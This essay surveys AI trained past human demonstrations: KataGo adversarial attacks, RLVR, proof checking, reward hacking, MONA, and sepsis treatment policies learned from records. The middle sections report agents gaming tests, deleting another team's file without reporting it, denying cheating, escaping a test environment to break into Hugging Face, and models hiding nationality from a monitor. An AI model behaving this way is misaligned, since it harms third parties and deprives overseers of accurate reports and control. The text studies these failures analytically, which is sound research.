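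The adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. A person can see the threat much earlier. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

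The attack works because self-play rarely produces these positions. Suppose they arose in one self-play game in 100,000 and KataGo lost every time. Those losses would make up only 0.001 per cent of its games, so training would do little to correct the weakness. An opponent who creates such positions in almost every game makes them nearly 100,000 times as common. Limiting how far KataGo's policy can move from a base policy wouldn't prevent this, because the opponent's play has changed, not KataGo's policy.

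Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People using the same strategy have beaten several other top programs more reliably.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The updated program almost always beat the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against it and against two other defences:

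| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first adversary in the table found a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. The others used variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender. In the nine-round experiment, the program learned to beat every adversary it had trained against but remained vulnerable to new ones. The defences still made attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81 per cent of games against light search won only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

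The fault also appeared in a different type of network, which ruled out the explanation that it comes from networks looking mainly at small patches of the board. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own habits has little incentive to explore the positions that both neglect. They suggest training against more varied opponents, and Wang and colleagues name AlphaStar's league as one possible way to do this.

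Humans judge these positions better than a program that beats every human in normal play. Designers might use this, for instance by having a program search longer when its evaluation differs sharply from a human-trained one. Neither study tested such a safeguard, and it would also flag moves like move 37. The studies show that a program can have a serious undiscovered weakness even after a long record of superhuman play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without discovering this one.

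### Why games are the easiest case

AlphaGo Zero used the exact rules of Go to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and score the finished game. Its search could therefore test moves that no person had played, without needing a learned model to predict the resulting position. In most other tasks, when a learned policy departs from its demonstrators' usual behaviour, its predictions of the consequences become less reliable.

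The winner of a game is certain, so the proxy reward is almost exactly the true reward. A program that wins by an ugly or unfamiliar move has still won, and the move affects nothing outside the game. The two rewards can still differ slightly. AlphaGo Zero trained under scoring rules designed for computers, because human scoring is ambiguous when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the computer rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo then lost on points in a position that human players would have considered a win for KataGo.

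Game programs can make mistakes during training without harming anyone. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. A courier firm couldn't learn its routes by the same trial and error, because its mistakes would delay real deliveries.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says move 37 was a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. His claim is most convincing for problems where a computer can simulate the consequences of an action or check the answer exactly. Without either, we can't tell beforehand whether an action that a human would choose one time in 10,000 will be brilliant or disastrous.

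## Language models trained past human text on checkable tasks

In mathematics and programming, as in games, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Developers use these checks to train language models beyond imitation. The base model, which has learned to predict human text, practises on problems, and the automatic checks determine its reward. Researchers call this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

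### How the training works

One round goes like this:

1. Pick a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. Have the model write several solutions, reasoning step by step.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches or its program passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.

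On checkable tasks, nobody has to demonstrate or judge solutions. But the model learns only from its own attempts, so training can't reinforce a correct solution until the model has produced one. If it solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, it has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a batch of eight attempts. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, that chance is less than 1 per cent.

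A simple alternative would be to draw answers from the base model until one passes the check. If 2 per cent of its answers pass, this makes each passing answer 50 times as likely as before. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, this policy is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.02, and its expected hidden harm is at most 50 times the base model's. Training has no such limit, because it can also concentrate probability on one kind of passing answer.

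### New ability or more frequent success

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only makes the base model's rare successes more frequent. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2 per cent and k is 100, that probability is 87 per cent. A model that usually fails on a single attempt may therefore already be able to find the answer.

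Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single try, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models with up to 32 billion weights. On one set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved on a single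 try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that each model rarely solved. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The base model also gives the trained model's solutions a high probability, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. This second test covered only two problems.

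When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve the base model's rare successes, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell well below its level without the penalty. The penalty does little to preserve rare successes because it is averaged over what the new policy does, so it barely increases when the policy stops producing a rare solution. Dropping a solution that the base model finds 2 per cent of the time adds only 0.02 nats. This doesn't explain why adding the penalty lowered pass@128.

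By contrast, a small model trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger reasoning model, beat its own base version at every k tested.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on more varied tasks, and periodically reset the base policy in the KL penalty to a recent copy of the model. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

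The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that a base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total hid the gain. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. The paper says the base model "cannot reach at all" the newly solved problems, which is too strong, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

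According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur because, on problems the base model rarely solves, training can settle on a wrong approach before the right one has turned up in any batch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training improves a model's arithmetic answers without reshaping how the model internally represents reasoning errors. This favours the view that training mostly changes which answers the model gives.

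*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes an intermediate position, which seems the most convincing. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. The model then completes the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.4 per cent. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds in 7.7 per cent of attempts and its pass@256 is practically 100 per cent. It can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

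The density ratio also multiplies across steps, as it does when a quantilizer chooses every turn of a long trip. Each correct step becomes only 1.19 times as likely, but the complete solution becomes about 5,400 times as likely.

### Proofs that no human had found

Models have since proved results that no human had. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space it takes to turn a needle in every direction.

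A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that half of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only like a fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the new proofs rule out such slow growth for the permanent, and that the two companies' arguments look similar.

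According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's models had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier, in a proof of 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

So human demonstrations don't set the limit on what a model can do after learning from them. But the proofs don't settle the dispute about pass@k, because we don't know how often the base models would have produced such proofs without further training. If the rate were one in a trillion attempts, no test could distinguish it from zero.

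In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI had released on one day in October. The company's model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced a result for roughly one in eleven, though some results covered only special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, which is too little for an enormous search with thousands of agents on each problem.

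### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker can verify a model's proof even when no mathematician has thought of that proof before. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language in which every statement and proof step has an exact form. Someone, often another model, translates the theorem and its proof into Lean, which accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Aaronson considers this a higher standard of correctness than journals normally demand.

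Whether a proof passes the checker doesn't depend on how the model found it or how strange it looks. Even if a policy is a trillion times as likely as the base model to produce an argument, the checker will reject that argument if it is invalid. The thousands of failed attempts in OpenAI's October release used computing time, but a checker would have rejected all of them.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. If a translation introduced such a condition by mistake, Lean would accept a worthless proof. The formal statement is therefore a proxy for the intended one, though a good one, because an expert can check a few lines of definitions without reading the proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release,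 nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Only 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

A certificate also doesn't help anyone understand the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the new papers explains routine matters at length but introduces its central idea without comment. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". The lack of understanding matters less for safety than for mathematics, because a proof's correctness harms no one, even if nobody understands the proof. However, running a program that looks correct but that nobody understands can do harm.

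### Gaming the check

Most checks are weaker than Lean's. Tests cover only a few of the practically unlimited inputs a program could receive, so a model can pass them with a program that stores the expected answers instead of solving the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The further a task goes beyond the demonstrators' abilities, the weaker the evidence that a passing answer was reached honestly. Suppose a policy draws from the base model until an answer passes the tests. If the base model solves a task honestly in 2 per cent of attempts and passes by cheating in 0.1 per cent, about 5 per cent of the passing answers are cheats. On a harder task that it solves honestly in only 0.01 per cent of attempts, the same rate of cheating makes about 91 per cent of the passing answers cheats.

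Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. By December 2026 it covered 20 models, and the rates varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
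| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes one of the runs. An agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The task looked complete because the space was free.

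Cheating rates vary among models from a single developer, which suggests that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of this kind of training. But the rates depend on which scenarios the testers chose, and detection is imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in records of other models' work on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested cheated unprompted and that most denied it when asked.

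InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Checking only the final answers would have rewarded this cheating.

One agent's cheat can serve as a demonstration for others, who may copy it even after it has been caught. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected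 the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still did. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those who had seen no cheat.

### Tasks without a complete check

Automatic checks differ in how much of the true reward they cover:

| Task | What the check establishes | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
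| Formal proof | Every step is valid | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Problem with a known answer | The final answer is right | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Programming | The program passes its tests | Faults on other inputs, security holes |
| Conversation | Nothing automatic | Flattery, persuasive errors |
| Work on a computer or in the world | At most, that a stated goal was reached | Damage along the way |

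*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) names conversation and computer use as settings so complex that it is hard to write a reward that matches what people want. Rewards for advice, management and policy also seem hard to write, since the effects can take years to appear and people may disagree about what counts as success. Developers can still train on such tasks by using a model of human approval as the reward, but that reward is again a proxy that a learner can exploit.

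Adding a monitor to the reward can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending emails with malicious software. A scanner detects the software, and the developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm. Further training might then teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner doesn't recognise it.

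### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a method for tasks like these. They call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a learner can discover a plan that pays off many steps later for reasons that no person understands. With MONA, the learner picks the action that maximises

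immediate reward + overseer's approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The learner can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks sensible in advance to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 for correctness, and the program then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 2.0, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 1 in either case, so training gives the model no reason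 to make its tests trivial.

Averaged over ten runs of each method, the results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training achieved a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured reward. The model was initially instructed to program badly, which left it room to improve but made the set-up less natural.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that signalled nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more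 doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor almost never detected the signals. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both. A fully short-sighted agent with reliable approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval unreliable, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, it could succeed without cheating at some planning distance.

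Approval must not depend on an action's results, because an overseer who waits to see them before approving the action brings back the problem that the method is meant to solve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model made from each summary, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write a program that stores the expected answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. The learner still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

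Under MONA, the learner gives up good plans along with bad ones when the overseer can't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA can still exceed human performance, since people can recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. But they doubt that it would find a move like AlphaGo's move 37. They deliberately accept this limit, which Silver and Sutton object to.

One of the October proofs, which settles the unique games conjecture, suggests how much this could hold back mathematics. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, calling the proof's central construction "alien craziness". An overseer with her expertise might well have not approved the early steps, and that caution would have gained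 nothing because Lean could check the result.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems, reasoning that these systems could do only limited harm and that developers could watch for cheating instead. The break-in at Hugging Face 18 months later makes the claim of limited harm less convincing, and the results on hidden or denied cheating weaken the case for relying on monitoring.

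## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Several groups have used offline reinforcement learning to look for better treatment policies in hospital records of what doctors did and which patients survived. Most often they have studied sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They use records because an algorithm can't experiment on intensive-care patients, and no program can check a prescription the way Lean checks a proof.

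Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. If blood pressure stays low, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give and when, so similar patients receive different treatments, and a learning algorithm can compare the results.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on records from a Boston teaching hospital, which included 17,083 suitable admissions, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. They built it like this:

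1. Divide each patient's first few days into four-hour steps, described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Group similar steps into 750 clusters, and treat each cluster as a state.
3. Sort the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, including none, which makes 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.
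5. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the resulting model, where a patient who survives 90 days earns 100 and one who dies earns −100.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more frequent use of vasopressors. Doctors in the test hospitals gave patients vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30 per cent.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician at 84.5. Because later rewards count slightly less, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of between 2 and 8 per cent for typical stays, compared with an actual rate of 16.4 per cent in the test hospitals. Such a large gain would be very surprising, since they note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had all failed.

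### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

The estimate came from importance weighting, the same method that works badly for long courier trips. It relies on patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have, and it weights each patient by the product of the density ratios at every step.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors give that dose half the time. A patient who receives a different dose even once has zero weight in the estimate, and over ten steps only about one patient in 1,024 receives the recommended dose every time. In a hospital with 4,000 patients, the estimate therefore depends on about four of them. The policy's estimated death rate is zero if none of the four dies and 25 per cent if one does.

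The estimate is right on average if the recorded states contain everything relevant, but it can vary wildly. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias. Komorowski and colleagues did this, and also scored a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time, so that one disagreement with the doctor doesn't remove a patient entirely. But a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 if the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions and doctors choose equally between the recommended dose and one alternative.

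Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the method in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using a similar policy and records from the same Boston hospital. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the authors. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

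With so few patients, a policy's score depends on which patients are counted. Under one version of the method, giving no one fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. Only untreated patients count towards that policy's score, and doctors leave patients untreated because they are less ill.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 versions of the model that its developers built, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair to doctors in difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the AI Clinician's score if its advice was different.

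In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers replied that if a bias towards healthy patients had driven their result, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressors. This answers only part of the objection, because a policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still get a misleadingly high score if the patients whose treatment matched its advice were less ill than the rest.

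### Reasons that the record leaves out

Importance weighting also fails when doctors act on something that the record doesn't contain. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the record, but a doctor at the bedside can see that half of them are sicker. In this invented example, a drug prevents a fifth of deaths in both groups, and doctors mostly give it to the sicker patients:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
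|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly sicker | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less sick | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A learner given only the bottom row will estimate that the drug nearly doubles the death rate. This problem is called confounding. As with the unrecorded crowds on the canal path, more data wouldn't help, and neither would pessimism, because both choices are common in the data. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that confounding is harder to correct over a series of decisions than for a single one.

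Engineers can also lose recorded information when they simplify it. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, then recovers after a vasopressor, within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so a learner could conclude that patients with normal blood pressure should get the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as a first compromise with the available data.

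### Rare advice and unstable estimates

When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard learner on the sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The learner estimated that minimal treatment was better despite having almost no record of its results, a mistake that pessimism is designed to prevent.

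The AI Clinician's rule about transitions seen fewer than five times was a partial safeguard. According to its developers, doctors took the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so the density ratio in those states is below 20. It is at least 20 in the other 237, and the ratios multiply over a stay that averages about 14 steps.

Small modelling choices also changed the recommended treatments. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 per cent.

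The AI Clinician's estimated advantage over doctors wasn't stable. Komorowski and colleagues kept its policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower limit of the AI Clinician's estimated value exceeded the upper limit of the doctors' in 66.4 per cent of the clusterings.

As further evidence for the AI Clinician, its developers reported that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. But Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for random advice and for advice never to treat, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The developers also simulated the doctors' own policy and predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, when the real one was 22.5. This shows that the model describes ordinary treatment well, but it doesn't test what happens when treatment changes, which the AI Clinician's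 advantage depends on.

In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues call the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and they never claimed otherwise.

### Staying near ordinary treatment

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have often given, and policies similar to the doctors' own. They think a learner might find which of the usual decisions work best, so that doctors can more often match the best of their colleagues, but they don't expect it to discover a brilliant treatment that nobody has tried. Importance weighting also works best for policies that resemble ordinary care, because more patients were treated as the policy recommends.

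Some later systems depart less from what doctors do. The policy in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends about as much fluid as doctors give, and would raise the share of patients on vasopressors in the first two hours from 10.7 to 14.1 per cent. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains a policy to copy recorded treatments, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. In its ideal form, this method produces the same kind of policy as a KL penalty, one that never recommends a treatment doctors never give. Both systems were evaluated only on records, so the evidence that they would help patients has the same weaknesses as the evidence for earlier systems, though the smaller departures make those weaknesses less severe.

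### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, asks a much narrower question. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine, and sometimes add a second one, vasopressin. Each hour, the learned rule decides only whether to start vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived it from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and compared it with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 others:

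| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Clinicians already give this drug, but under the rule they would give it nearly three times as often. The increase would be even larger among the kinds of patient who now rarely get it.

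After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule. An unrecorded variable could explain all of this association if it were linked to both matching the rule and survival by a factor of about 1.46, which is a fairly weak link. The records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, and either might be linked that strongly. The association was also no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight.

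*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled estimate from randomised trials that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce deaths by 5 per cent, with a plausible range from 13 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. It urges caution about the OVISS result because it is better than this estimate would suggest. However, the trials didn't test the same timing, and some earlier analyses suggest that vasopressin helps more in less severe shock.

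A small study, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, November 2026), found a possible harm from starting vasopressin early. It examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25, slightly above the learned rule's median. Nine of the 19 patients who got it earlier developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with five of the 38 who should have had it under the protocol but didn't. Death rates were 30.6 per cent when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6 per cent when they didn't. Two-thirds of the departures from the protocol were failures to start vasopressin, so the difference in death rates isn't clear evidence against starting early. This study also relies on records and has the same problem of confounding.

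### What only a trial can settle

Records can suggest which common decisions to prefer and can expose an obviously bad policy. But only a trial that randomly assigns patients or hospitals to the learned policy or to usual care can show that the policy treats patients better than doctors do. Random assignment balances the groups on average, even on factors nobody recorded, and every patient counts towards the result.

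By late 2026, no randomised trial appears to have shown that a learned policy for sepsis saves lives. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, a review of trials of AI and other decision support, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) say that most studies in the field concentrate on developing models. Published summaries can hide the lack of trials. The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes OVISS as a prospective trial, but Kalimouttou and colleagues state that they didn't test the rule prospectively.

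Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study with 64 participants at two sites, in which intensive-care doctors assess the AI Clinician at the bedside as it runs in real time. The study can show whether doctors find the system's advice sensible, but it is far too small to measure the effect on survival. Reliably detecting a fall in the death rate from 40 to 36 per cent would take about 4,600 patients.

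Larger trials are testing simpler versions of the same ideas. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* assigns hospitals in turn to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4. Both thresholds lie within current practice, and doctors may depart from them when they think a patient needs something else. In *ARISE FLUIDS*, Morgenstern (2026) discusses another randomised trial, which compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid, roughly the difference between the AI Clinician's advice and ordinary care. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial in which starting a vasopressor sooner improved control of shock. These trials can show whether earlier vasopressors help on average, but not whether a learned policy does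 better by choosing the moment for each patient.

A trial of a learned policy would also measure how doctors respond to its advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) sorts doctors' choices into treatments the AI mentioned, treatments close to those, and others. It then compares how often doctors chose the treatment experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always agreeing with the AI. A trial will understate what the policy could do if doctors follow good advice only half the time, and it won't show that the policy is safe on its own if they catch its worst mistakes.

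Gottesman and colleagues warn that a learned policy that works well in one hospital may work badly in another, or in the same hospital a year later if standard treatment changes.
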